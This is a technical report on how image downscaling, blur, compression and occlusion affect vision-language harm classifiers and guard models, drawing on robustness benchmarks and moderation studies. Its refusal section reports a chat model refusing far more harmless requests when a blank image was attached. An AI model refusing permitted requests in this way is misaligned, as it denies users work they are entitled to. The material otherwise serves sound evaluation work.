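# How Low Image Quality, Occlusion and Surface Cues Affect Vision-Language Harm Classifiers

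## How does a vision-language model decide that an image is harmful?

A harm classifier is a system that labels an image as harmful or not under a stated policy. Social platforms run harm classifiers on the photos users post, and AI developers run them on the pictures people send to chatbots. Many newer classifiers are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. An operator can give a VLM a photo and a written policy and receive a verdict, often with a reason.

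Apps often compress the photos, people repost them as small screenshots, and a sticker or a passer-by may cover part of the scene. The one element that breaks the policy may fill less than a thousandth of the frame. A classifier can then go wrong through region omission, which means failing to account for a part of the image that bears on the verdict. It can also go wrong by relying on a surface cue, a feature that often accompanies harmful or harmless images but does not settle whether the image breaks the policy. The likelihood of either failure depends partly on how much of the photo reaches the language model.

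### From upload to verdict

An operator may shrink a large photo, such as one 2,048 pixels wide and 1,536 high, before any model processes it. In a typical example, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of when VLMs refuse requests, scaled every image longer than 1,024 pixels down to that length before passing it to each model's own processor. Because the operator performs this step, a model's published specifications do not reveal it.

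The model's processor then fits the picture to the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into numerical vectors for the language model. Older encoders accept one fixed size. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a design called DeepStack, whose original version starts from a single 336-pixel view of the whole image. Other models cut the picture into tiles. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) describes a model family that processes up to 12 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, plus a small copy of the entire image to preserve the overall scene. A third approach keeps the image at or near its native resolution, so larger images produce more data. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models adopted this approach with Qwen2-VL, and their data volume now rises in small steps as the image grows, while the InternVL models add a whole tile at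 a time.

The encoder divides the image into a grid of patches, small squares that are typically 14 or 16 pixels on a side. It computes a vector for each patch, and a connecting module converts these vectors into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one token. With 16-pixel patches, each token represents a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Qwen3-VL's version of DeepStack also feeds vectors from several depths of the encoder into the language model to preserve visual information. This does not raise the resolution. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* notes that Qwen's extra entries have the same grid and token count as the main one, whereas the original DeepStack added finer crops.

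The language model receives the image tokens along with a policy prompt. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) prints the full template for NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter moderation model. The template contains an instruction to act as a safety classifier, a list of 24 categories from violence to economic harm, the user's message and image, and the required answer format. The model must answer safe or unsafe, and name the violated categories if the operator wants them. An operator can replace the default list with a custom policy. The model can also write a short chain of reasoning before the verdict, but this takes longer and did not uniformly improve accuracy in the paper's tests.

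A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so even a one-word verdict has a probability behind it. In *ICM-Assistant*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as whether an image was "sexy", converted the output into a probability of a positive reply, and counted anything above 0.5 as a yes. They tested two rules for children under 13: a conservative one that limits clothing style and bare skin, and a looser one that prohibits only sexual poses. The general model LLaVA-v1.5 matched the human labels on 79% of validation images under the conservative rule and 68% under the looser one. After training on the relevant rule, it reached 99% and 97%, but the training and validation images came from the same collection, which inflates such figures.

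The policy also determines which parts of the photo matter. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) presents a model that checks an image against the policy supplied with it. One sample policy in the paper's supplement permits a photograph of a Nazi flag in a museum exhibit and forbids a profile picture with SS lightning bolts. A classifier that detects the emblem but not the display case around it would flag a harmless photo, so omitting a region can produce false alarms as well as misses.

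### What happens to a 60-pixel symbol

Suppose the 2,048-pixel photo contains a small symbol 60 pixels across, and that the symbol alone breaks the policy. When the photo's width becomes 336 pixels, every length shrinks by a factor of about 6.1:

60 × 336 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 10 pixels

The encoder divides the 336-pixel square into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. The symbol is narrower than one patch. If the symbol is square, it has shrunk from 3,600 pixels to about 97, roughly half the area of a patch, and it may be split across neighboring patches.

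This calculation is for an older encoder with a fixed input size. Newer models often use tiles or native resolution, so the same symbol keeps more detail. The token counts below use the formulas for the Qwen models in *VTCBench* (2025) and the tile sizes in *Qianfan-VL*, and assume that the photo fills a four-by-three grid of tiles.

| How the photo enters | Photo width | Symbol width | Width of one token | Tokens for the photo |
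|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed 336-pixel view | 336 px | 10 px | 14 px | 576 |
| Twelve 448-pixel tiles plus a small copy | 1,792 px | 52 px | 28 px | 3,328 |
| Qwen3-VL, after the operator shrinks the photo to 1,024 px | 1,024 px | 30 px | 32 px | 768 |
| Qwen3-VL, full size | 2,048 px | 60 px | 32 px | 3,072 |

The third row matters most in practice. A modern encoder gains little if an earlier program has already discarded three quarters of the pixels, and operators have a reason to shrink images because the full-size photo uses four times as many tokens. The arithmetic shows only how much detail can reach the model. The model may still recognise a bold shape at 10 pixels, or miss a symbol that reached it at full size.

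### The systems in use

Before VLMs, a typical harm classifier had two parts. *UnsafeBench* (2024) describes them as a feature extractor, often CLIP (a model that relates images to text), and a small component that uses the features to assign the image to a class. Q16, a widely used example, compares the image's features with two learned reference vectors, one for morally positive content and one for negative. Such a classifier gives a label or a score without an explanation. Its categories are also fixed during training. For example, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* points out that an operator cannot repurpose a detector trained only on sexual content to find political extremism.

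Platforms in 2025 and 2026 can choose among three broad types of system.

- Commercial moderation services hide the model behind an interface. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a service that returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag for each category. Alibaba Cloud's *Image Moderation with LLMs* describes a custom-trained Qwen model combined with smaller expert models. It advises customers to send images of at least 200 by 200 pixels, because lower resolutions reduce accuracy.
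- Dedicated guard models are VLMs that their makers have trained for moderation. Besides Nemotron 3.5 they include Meta's Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists among current guards, and SafeVision, which Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, built on the open model InternVL2.5. SafeVision returns a label alone or a label with an explanation.
- Prompted general VLMs are ordinary chat models with a moderation instruction. *UnsafeBench* tested GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP in this way, all of them since replaced.

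Some systems combine the designs. SafeQwen2.5-VL, which *GuardReasoner-Omni* also lists, attaches a small classifier with 20 harm categories to a general VLM, so one model both answers the user's question and scores the image.

VLMs don't always classify harmful images better than traditional classifiers do. In *UnsafeBench*, GPT-4V scored highest overall among eight systems, but not on hateful or deceptive images, and it missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos. Xu and colleagues report that small general VLMs often do worse than traditional classifiers, while large ones are slow and expensive to run on every upload. Their own guard model reached 91.3% accuracy on a test set they assembled, well ahead of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o.

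A classifier can detect harm in an image only if it checks images for that kind of harm. OpenAI lists sexual content, violence and self-harm among the categories that accept images, but it lists hate and harassment as text only, and an image sent without text scores 0 in those two. If the 60-pixel symbol were a hate emblem and the photo were sent without text, the hate score would be 0 however sharp the photo was, so blur would not explain the miss.

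An explanation helps a reviewer check a verdict, but the model generates the explanation too, and it may be wrong even when the verdict is right. Wu and colleagues found such cases. An example response in Alibaba Cloud's manual describes a large knife lying next to some magazines and assigns the image to the category "terrorism", with a confidence of 80 out of 100. The description is fluent, but it doesn't establish whether the label is correct.

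### Recall, false positives and refusals

Recall is the share of harmful images that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless images that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a classifier that flagged every image would have perfect recall.

*VModA* (2025) presents a moderation method built on general VLMs and also tests commercial services on 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 neutral images. Microsoft's Azure service had a recall of 97%, and its reported precision (the share of flagged images that were harmful) implies a false-positive rate of about 7%. The same service flagged 6% of 300 frames from videos of school bullying. *VModA* counts every frame as a violation under child-protection rules that the service had never received, and suggests that mild violence fell below its detection threshold. The VLMs in the paper's own method had the bullying rule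 in the prompt, and the version with GPT-4o flagged 95% of the frames. The bullying set contained no harmless frames, so it can't be used to measure either system's false-positive rate.

Singh and colleagues measured an average false-positive rate of 3.0% for Nemotron 3.5 and 2.6% for Llama Guard 4 on harmless exam questions, diagrams and documents. At 3%, a platform that received a million such images would wrongly flag 30,000. Document-like images caused most of the errors, apparently because forms and scanned pages resemble private records.

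The decision threshold is the score above which the system flags an image. Lowering it raises both recall and the false-positive rate. In OpenAI's sample output for a frame from a war film, the violence score of 0.86 is flagged, but the graphic violence score of 0.38 is not. Many operators use more than one threshold. Alibaba Cloud sorts confidence scores into high, medium and low risk, and recommends blocking high-risk images, sending medium-risk ones to human reviewers and ignoring low-risk ones unless the platform needs high recall. Slight blur can change the verdict on a photo by moving its score from just above a threshold to just below it, even though the score has hardly changed. The flip rate is the share of images whose verdict changes after an alteration such as blur. OpenAI warns that policies relying on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

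Unlike classifiers that only output a score, VLMs can refuse to answer. If a model flags 60 of 100 harmful images, passes 10 and refuses to answer for 30, its recall is 90% if refusals count as flags, 60% if they count as errors, and 86% if they are discarded. All three rules occur in the literature. *UnsafeBench* treated refusals as unsafe verdicts, on the grounds that the image had triggered the model's safeguards. *VModA* counted them as errors when it queried models directly. On the pornographic and neutral images, refusals made up 71% of DeepSeek-VL's errors, 77% of MiniCPM-V's and none of GPT-4o's. *VModA*'s own method samples ten answers and ignores any refusals.

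Treating a refusal as a detection is risky because the refusal may have little to do with what the image shows. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports a test in which researchers attached a blank canvas to harmless text requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63% on requests that merely sounded toxic and stayed at 2% on plainly neutral ones. These were ordinary chat requests, not moderation tasks, but the added refusals can't have been detections of harm in the image, because the canvas was blank. A test of a harm classifier therefore needs a written rule for refusals, and another for technical failures, since a moderation service can return an error instead of scores.

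### Four kinds of difficulty

A corruption is a change to an image, such as blur, noise, compression or resizing, that isn't designed to fool a particular model. *VModA* gives the everyday example of a photo that loses sharpness and resolution as it passes through networks. The shrinking step in the pipeline above is also a corruption, introduced by the moderation system itself. Later sections cover how much such changes reduce accuracy.

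Occlusion, the covering of part of an image, can change the correct verdict as well as the classifier's. Under one of the sample policies in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, a readable photo of a passport is a violation, but a released document with its sensitive lines properly blacked out is safe, so a classifier that passes the document is correct.

Obscured content has nothing in front of it but is hard to notice because it is small, faint or blended into the scene. *VModA* mentions images with small bloodstains among those that other detectors missed. Because all the evidence is in the picture, a miss is the classifier's error, unless resizing erased the detail first. One remedy is to zoom in on regions of the image, though this has drawbacks.

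In an optimised attack, someone uses a particular model's internal workings to calculate a slight change to the image, meant to reverse that model's verdict. *UnsafeBench* tested such attacks separately from random noise and left GPT-4V out of the attack tests because its internals were not public. Random noise requires no knowledge of the model, and a classifier's tolerance of it does not show how well the classifier would withstand a deliberate attack. Optimised attacks are outside the main question here, which concerns images that are difficult without anyone having tuned them to be.

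## How far does poor image quality lower accuracy?

Most everyday losses of image quality lower recent VLMs' accuracy on general questions about pictures by a few points at most. A small number of alterations lower it by 10 to 34 points. The evidence on harm classifiers is much more limited and comes mainly from random-noise tests on older systems.

The broadest measurement comes from *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026), which altered the same test images in 133 ways and recorded how often 11 open models still chose the right answer. The task was general question answering, not harm classification.

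### How the benchmark works

The models belong to four families: five versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, three of InternVL3.5, two of Molmo2, and the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They range from 4 to 30 billion parameters. All have published weights, so the results don't cover closed commercial models. Two of the Qwen models write out long reasoning before they answer. Saxena and colleagues report those two separately, so the averages below cover the other nine.

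Of the 49 kinds of alteration, 42 come in three strengths and seven are either applied or not, such as removing the color or turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. The alterations include blur, noise, fog and rain, compression, warping, changes of color and brightness, resizing, added text or watermarks, and three ways of covering part of the image. Saxena and colleagues chose the strengths for each kind separately. For example, they set JPEG quality to 80, 50 and 20 out of 100, and darkened images to 70%, 30% and 10% of their original brightness.

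Each model answered multiple-choice questions from two existing sets. MMBench tests perception and everyday reasoning, and the benchmark uses 869 of its 4,329 questions. MMMU-Pro covers 30 subjects with professional-level questions that each have ten possible answers, and the benchmark uses 532 of its 2,658 questions. Each question's wording and official answer stayed the same however the image was altered.

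One point of accuracy on MMBench equals about nine questions, so differences of a point or less between two alterations mean little. Saxena and colleagues fixed the random settings so that every model saw the same altered pictures, which makes the results repeatable. Testing on a different fifth of the questions could still have produced slightly different numbers.

### Small losses on average, large ones in a few cases

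At the mildest setting, 80% of the combinations of model and image alteration lost at most one point on MMBench. Even at the strongest setting, just over half lost at most three points, while a tenth lost more than ten. The average loss was about 0.7 points for mild alterations, 1.9 for medium and 4.6 for strong.

These averages combine alterations that barely lower accuracy with a few that lower it a lot. The table shows the accuracy loss on MMBench for two families, each averaged over three models. Shot noise is the grain typical of photos taken in poor light. Pixelation replaces fine detail with coarse blocks. Glass blur imitates the view through frosted glass, zoom blur imitates a camera zooming during the exposure, and elastic warping bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber.

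| Alteration | Qwen3-VL, mild | Qwen3-VL, strong | InternVL3.5, mild | InternVL3.5, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |

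Compression is probably the most common form of image damage on social platforms, but it had almost no effect on accuracy here. At a JPEG quality of 20, the nine models' answers changed from right to wrong on between 0.8% and 4.3% of MMBench questions, and some wrong answers became right.

Strong upsampling lowered every model's accuracy on MMBench more than any other alteration, with losses from 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B to 33.9 for Molmo2-8B. This result is hard to interpret because upsampling enlarges an image by filling in new pixels between the old ones, which alone should not destroy what the picture shows. Saxena and colleagues blame interpolation artifacts, but they specify the alteration only by its scale factor (1.5, 3 or 6). If their procedure also cropped the enlarged image, or shrank it first, the loss would have a simpler cause. Elastic warping is easier to interpret, and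 its largest loss was 28.8 points, for InternVL3.5-8B.

Shrinking images is closer to what a moderation system does before it passes a photo to the model. Reducing the images to 15% of their original scale lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 points for the Qwen models, 6.7 for Molmo2, 8.8 for Gemma and 9.7 for InternVL3.5. Those losses are modest for such a severe reduction, perhaps because many MMBench questions concern the main subject or the whole scene, which can remain recognizable after heavy shrinking. The 60-pixel symbol in the earlier example would shrink to 9 pixels wide, so the average loss on general questions is a poor estimate of the loss on small content.

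The loss also depended on the kind of question. On MMBench, questions about image style and questions comparing attributes lost the most, an average of 5.3 points each across all the alterations. Questions about the relationship between people lost 4.6 points. Applying a policy on bullying or sexual exploitation can depend on judging such relationships, although MMBench tests this with ordinary pictures.

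Larger models were not reliably more robust. Saxena and colleagues measured the share of the 133 settings in which a model lost more than a tenth of its original accuracy. The share was 9.8% for the 4-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, 8.3% for the 8-billion version and 9.0% for the 14-billion version. It was 3.8% for both the smallest and largest Qwen models.

### Why visible damage is a poor guide

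Mild glass blur lowered the nine models' accuracy by 8.1 points on average, even though a person can still read the blurred picture easily. The loss was 5.6 points for Qwen3-VL-30B and almost 11 for Gemma and the smallest InternVL model. Saxena and colleagues report an average loss of only 1.6 points from darkening an image to a tenth of its brightness, a change that looks far more drastic.

The reported average loss of 1.6 points under severe darkening is probably too low. The paper's breakdown by model family shows that the three Qwen models lost 4.0 points under the same darkening. For the overall average to be 1.6, the other six models could have lost only about 0.4 points each on average. Yet those six changed between 3.8% and 6.6% of their answers from right to wrong, more than most of the Qwen models did. Even if the true average is 4 points, the mild blur lowered accuracy about twice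 as much as the severe darkening.

The mismatch appears mainly between different kinds of damage. Within a single kind, more damage usually means more errors. On MMBench, the rank correlation between damage strength and accuracy loss was 0.71 (it would be 1 if every increase in strength increased the loss). In 30% of the series, some stronger setting lowered accuracy less than a weaker one. On MMMU-Pro, the correlation was only 0.34, and such reversals occurred in 56% of the series.

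"Mild" blur and "severe" darkening can be compared only roughly, because the labels rank settings within one kind of alteration, and blur and darkness have no common scale. Even so, a moderator can't tell from the appearance of two damaged photos which one the model is more likely to misread.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in the vision encoder's patches. Darkening reduces every pixel by the same factor, so edges stay in place, neighboring areas keep their relative brightness, and the encoder can still find the same shapes. Glass blur moves pixels over short distances and makes outlines ragged inside each patch, though people can easily see past this. Elastic warping bends shapes across several patches. In both cases, the contents of a patch may no longer resemble what the encoder learned to recognize.

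Some results don't fit this hypothesis well. Inverting the colors leaves every edge in place, yet it lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on average. Strong shot noise doesn't move anything either, and the InternVL and Gemma models lost more than 12 points under it, though the Qwen and Molmo models lost only 5 or 6. Glass blur itself did less harm as it grew stronger. Perhaps the heavier smoothing hides some of the ragged detail that interferes with the encoder at the mild setting, but the paper doesn't test this. Resizing and geometric changes account for about two thirds of the 58 model and image-change pairings that lost more than 10 points on MMBench.

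Some of the accuracy lost to certain geometric changes may not be model error. Turning images upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points and mirroring them lowered it by 6.9, but the official answers stayed the same. For a question about what is on the left, mirroring the image changes the true answer, so a model that answers correctly for the mirrored image is marked wrong.

The effect of compression also depends on the task. *COD10K-C* (2026) tested four specialised detectors that outline camouflaged objects, such as animals that match their background. These detectors are not VLMs and don't classify harm, but their targets resemble obscured content. The study measures accuracy with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the true outline to 1 for a perfect match. Under JPEG compression, the most robust detector's score fell from 0.734 to 0.636. Fog lowered all four scores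 by only about 3%, while motion blur lowered one detector's score by a quarter. Compression roughens edges, which matters much more for tracing a faint outline than for naming the main object in a photo. Compression may therefore lower accuracy when a violation depends on a faint detail, even though it caused only tiny losses on MMBench.

### How much of the benefit of seeing is lost

A raw loss of accuracy understates the damage when a model can answer some questions without looking. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran each model with the image removed. They define two measures:

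visual gain = accuracy with the image − accuracy without the image

relative corruption error = accuracy lost through the alteration ÷ visual gain

Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images. Without images it got 42.0% by using clues in the questions and answer options, so the images added 48.2 points. Strong upsampling lowered its accuracy the most, by 30.2 points to 60.0%.

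30.2 ÷ 48.2 ≈ 63%

The model lost a third of its accuracy by the ordinary measure and 63% of the benefit of seeing the picture by the relative measure. A relative loss of 100% would mean that the model did as well with no image as with the damaged one, and a higher figure would mean that it did better with no image.

Relative error is less useful when the visual gain is small. The average gain was 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where models rely more on the text of the question. Qwen3-VL-4B gained 7.1 points from the MMMU-Pro images, or about 38 questions out of 532. Its worst loss was 7.4 points, which gives a relative error above 100%. Yet its average relative error was negative, because about three quarters of the alterations slightly improved its score. This does not show that damage helps the model, because a handful of lucky answers can change the sign when the gain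 covers so few questions.

A moderation classifier that checks a photo posted without text has only the image and the policy, so it can't rely on a question's wording. One that also reads a caption or chat message may keep a reasonable score on blurred images by relying on the text. An operator who reports only overall accuracy could then miss the loss of visual information.

Longer reasoning didn't make up for poor images. On MMBench, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.0 points on average, compared with about 2.5 for the ordinary version answering directly. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version did much better with clean images (50.0% against 35.2%), but its largest loss was 23.1 points, compared with 9.0 for the ordinary version. The reasoning version apparently relied more on the images, so poor quality lowered its accuracy more.

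The paper also ranks the models by mean corruption error, a measure from ImageNet-C, an older benchmark for image classifiers. The measure divides a model's error rate on each alteration by that of a reference model, here Gemma, and averages the results. Qwen3-VL-30B ranked first on MMBench, with 63% of Gemma's errors. But the ratio was also 63% on clean images (9.3% against 14.7%), so the ranking isn't evidence that Qwen resists damage better. The accuracy losses are a better guide to that. The ranking is still helpful to someone choosing a model, since total errors are what matter in use.

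### What tests of harm classifiers have measured

*UnsafeBench* (2024) is one of the few studies to test harm classifiers on altered images. Its classifiers are now of historical interest, but the design of its dataset and noise test still matters for anyone who wants to repeat the study.

The researchers used 158 search phrases to collect 12,932 images in 11 categories of harm. About 5,800 came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and about 7,100 from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Two of them labelled each image, and a third joined in when they disagreed. They judged 4,048 images unsafe and 6,098 safe. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

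The *UnsafeBench* researchers excluded the remaining 2,786 images, more than a fifth of the total, because they could not label them safe or unsafe. Blur and unreadable text were among the reasons. Excluding these images was sensible, since an image without a clear label can't show whether a classifier is right. But the accuracy scores therefore come from a cleaner set of images than the one the researchers collected, while a platform must still decide what to do with blurry uploads.

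For the noise test, the researchers took 500 images that a classifier had judged correctly, added Gaussian noise, and counted how many verdicts remained correct. They repeated the sampling three times for each of seven classifiers. On real photos, the five older classifiers kept at least 99.9% of their correct verdicts. Of the two VLMs, InstructBLIP kept 99.5% and LLaVA kept 94.5%. On AI-generated images, LLaVA kept 95.9%.

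The noise in *UnsafeBench* could change no pixel value by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Most people would not notice it. The Gaussian noise in the tests by Saxena and colleagues has a standard deviation of 0.02 at its mildest and 0.10 at its strongest, so even the mildest level typically changes pixels by more than the maximum in *UnsafeBench*. At that level, accuracy on MMBench rose by a fraction of a point, probably by chance. The near-perfect scores of the older classifiers thus show that they tolerate almost invisible noise, but not how they would handle a photo taken at night.

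LLaVA lost about 28 of every 500 correct verdicts, but the noise may not have caused all of those losses. Many VLMs choose their words partly at random, so they can give the same photo different answers on different runs. The test included only photos that LLaVA had judged correctly the first time. If it repeated its verdict 95% of the time on identical photos, it would score about 95% on a second run even without noise. The five older classifiers compute a fixed score, so they would not have this problem.

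*UnsafeBench* does not report a second run of the robustness test on the unaltered photos, which would have helped distinguish between the two explanations. Its other results show that VLM verdicts could vary for reasons unrelated to image quality. GPT-4V's overall F1 score, which combines recall with precision, was 0.61, 0.68 or 0.71 depending on which of three prompts the researchers used. When they trained LLaVA on their own labelled images, it kept 98.6% of its correct verdicts under the same noise. The training may have made the model more tolerant of noise or more consistent in its answers.

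*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) more recently tested how noise affects NudeNet, a nudity detector that was also among the five older classifiers in *UnsafeBench*. NudeNet is a conventional image classifier, not a VLM. The researchers used it while training image generators to stop producing nudity. NudeNet scored the generated pictures, and the training then concentrated on the cases that still received high scores. Because the method relied on those scores, the researchers checked their reliability by adding Gaussian noise of increasing strength to generated pictures before NudeNet scored them.

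They describe the detector as highly resilient to moderate distortion, with confidence declining as noise increased. Their training method still beat the standard ones when it used the weakened scores, which is useful for their purpose but doesn't measure recall. If an operator flags pictures that score above 0.5, a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 changes no verdict, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 turns a detection into a miss. The test also used generated pictures, and results may differ on real photos.

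### Applying the general results to moderation

A brief search found no published test that varies blur, compression or resolution step by step on current guard models such as Llama Guard 4 or Nemotron 3.5. Such tests may exist, and companies may have run unpublished ones. For now, any estimate of how much blur lowers a modern harm classifier's accuracy has to be based on results from general question answering.

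Some of the pattern probably carries over to guard models, because they often start from the same families of general VLMs. SafeVision started from an earlier InternVL model, and Alibaba's moderation service started from Qwen. A guard model that keeps the original vision encoder is likely to keep its weaknesses. If mild glass blur prevents the encoder from representing an object properly, a new policy prompt will not restore the missing information.

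The size of the effect is much less certain. According to a summary by Saxena and colleagues, Usama and colleagues (2025) found in *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* that sensitivity to image damage differs between tasks. Harm classification involves several tasks. A model may recognise a street fight in a very blurred photo from the rough arrangement of bodies, but it needs fine detail to read a slur on a T-shirt. Training on moderation data could also make a guard model more or less sensitive to damage than the general model it came from.

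An estimate for a platform also depends on how often each kind of damage occurs there. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisMoDAI*, an analysis tool that they demonstrated on an older captioning model called BLIP-2, set out the usual definition of corruption robustness. It is the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the corruptions a system meets and weighted by how common each one is:

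robustness = Σ (how often corruption *c* occurs) × (accuracy under corruption *c*)

The averages over all 133 settings treat each one as equally common, which no platform would find realistic. As an illustration, take the InternVL3.5 losses on MMBench. If half of all uploads were heavily compressed, 5% had strong motion blur and the rest were clean, the expected loss would be:

0.50 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 7.3 ≈ 0.7 points

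If all the uploads were clean but the operator's own resizing step had the effect of mild upsampling, accuracy would fall by 3.8 points, because every photo would pass through that step. Damage that the moderation system itself introduces therefore deserves particular attention, even when each photo looks fine afterwards.

To work out how much more harm a classifier misses when its accuracy drops, we need to know how many of the new errors are harmful photos passed and how many are harmless photos flagged. Multiple-choice tests can't provide this. If 50 of 1,000 photos break the policy and blur causes ten more wrong verdicts, accuracy falls by one point. If all ten are harmful photos that the classifier now passes, recall falls by 20 points. If all ten are harmless photos that it now flags, recall doesn't change and the false-positive rate rises by about one point.

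The drop in accuracy can also understate how many answers change, because new correct answers offset some of the new errors. On MMBench, strong alterations turned 6.3% of the models' answers from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by about 4.6 points, but 8.1% of answers changed in correctness. In moderation, the corresponding figure would be the flip rate, the share of images whose verdict changes. Compression could change the verdict on many users' photos while barely affecting a platform's overall accuracy.

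## What happens when part of the image is covered?

Covering part of an image usually lowers recent VLMs' accuracy on general questions by a few points. The effect on a harm classifier depends on what is covered. A changed verdict can be correct, as in the earlier example of a document with its sensitive lines blacked out.

### When the correct verdict changes

The earlier example policy allows hate emblems only in museum exhibits. Suppose a photo shows an emblem in a display case next to a crowded poster, and someone puts a sticker on the photo before uploading it.

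| What the sticker hides | Correct verdict on the covered photo | What a changed verdict means |
|---|---|---|
| The emblem (the decisive evidence) | Harmless, because nothing prohibited is visible | Correct, if the original photo was a violation |
| The display case (context) | Unclear, unless other signs of a museum remain | A reasonable response to missing information, or an error if enough context remains |
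| The poster (a distraction) | Same as before | A new error, or the correction of an old one |

The first row assumes that the policy applies to what viewers can see. That is a natural reading of ordinary nudity rules, since a censor bar hides what they prohibit. But a rule against sharing intimate images without consent could still forbid the photo, because the bar doesn't undo the harm to the person in it. An operator therefore has to decide whether each rule applies to the visible image or the scene behind it, and a tester has to relabel the covered images accordingly.

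The harm in a meme often comes from the combination of its words and picture, so changing either can make the meme harmless. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a moderation system that replaces the hateful text or picture so that people no longer judge the meme hateful.

A flip rate that mixes the three situations is hard to interpret. If stickers hide the decisive evidence in 30 of 100 harmful photos, a classifier that changes exactly those 30 verdicts has a flip rate of 30% but makes no mistakes. A classifier that still flags all 100 has a flip rate of 0% but raises 30 false alarms.

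### General accuracy on covered images

Saxena and colleagues' benchmark of altered images includes three kinds of mask. A random mask blocks 5%, 15% or 25% of the picture's area. A grid mask lays a pattern over the whole picture, at a density of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. A central mask blocks the middle, with a ratio of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Saxena and colleagues don't specify whether that ratio refers to area or to the length of each side. A ratio of 0.5 would cover half the picture if it refers to area, but a quarter if it refers to side length.

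The paper reports a loss from covering part of the image only if it is among the model's five largest losses at that strength. The table shows the largest loss from any type of cover, in percentage points. If none is among the five, the table shows the fifth-largest loss, which is an upper limit on the loss from covering.

| Model | MMBench, mild | MMBench, strong | MMMU-Pro, mild | MMMU-Pro, strong |
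|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.2 (random) | 6 to 7 (center) | ≤ 0 | ≤ 2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.3 (grid) | ≤ 7.8 | ≤ 1.2 | ≤ 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.2 (random) | 5.7 (center) | 3.7 (grid) | 7.4 (grid) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | ≤ 2.3 | ≤ 12.7 | 3.7 (grid) | ≤ 5.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2.8 (grid) | ≤ 12.7 | 4.3 (grid) | ≤ 6.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 1.1 (grid) | ≤ 11.4 | 1.2 (grid) | ≤ 4.6 |
| Molmo2-4B | 1.9 (grid) | 9.0 (center) | ≤ 0.9 | ≤ 1.9 |
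| Molmo2-8B | 1.1 (grid) | ≤ 8.7 | 1.2 (center) | ≤ 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | ≤ 2.3 | ≤ 11.4 | 3.7 (grid) | 5.6 (center) |

At medium strength on MMBench, no type of cover ranked in the top five for any Qwen, InternVL or Gemma model. On MMMU-Pro, medium grid masks lowered InternVL3.5-4B's score by 4.9 points and InternVL3.5-14B's by 2.5, and a medium random mask lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 4.9.

Given the upper limits, strong covers may have hurt the InternVL models too, not just Molmo2-4B. An InternVL model could have lost more than 9 points to a strong cover without the loss appearing in the list, because other alterations hurt it even more.

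The paper's comparison with Gemma's errors partly fills this gap, because the appendix gives a separate average for the three kinds of cover. On covered MMBench images, Qwen3-VL-30B made 64.5% as many errors as Gemma, almost the same as on clean images. Molmo2-4B made 78% as many errors as Gemma on clean images and about 86% as many on covered ones, so its lead over Gemma was smaller when images were covered.

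Grid masks account for most of the listed losses on MMMU-Pro. This may be because a grid affects the whole image and can cut through a diagram's labels and lines, although the paper doesn't test this explanation. A strong grid mask lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's score by 7.4 points. The images had added only 17.0 points to that score, so the mask removed about 44% of their benefit. Molmo2-4B lost more points on MMBench (9.0), but this was only about 21% of the benefit it got from the images.

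Some of these losses are unavoidable, because a mask can hide the details needed to answer a question, and a person would fail such questions too. The benchmark has no human scores on the covered images, so it can't show which losses were unavoidable.

A rough calculation suggests that most MMBench questions don't depend on one small area. Suppose that each did, that the area could be anywhere in the picture, and that hiding it left the model no better off than with no image. A random mask over a quarter of the picture would then remove a quarter of the visual benefit. For Qwen3-VL-30B, this would be:

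0.25 × 47.7 ≈ 12 points

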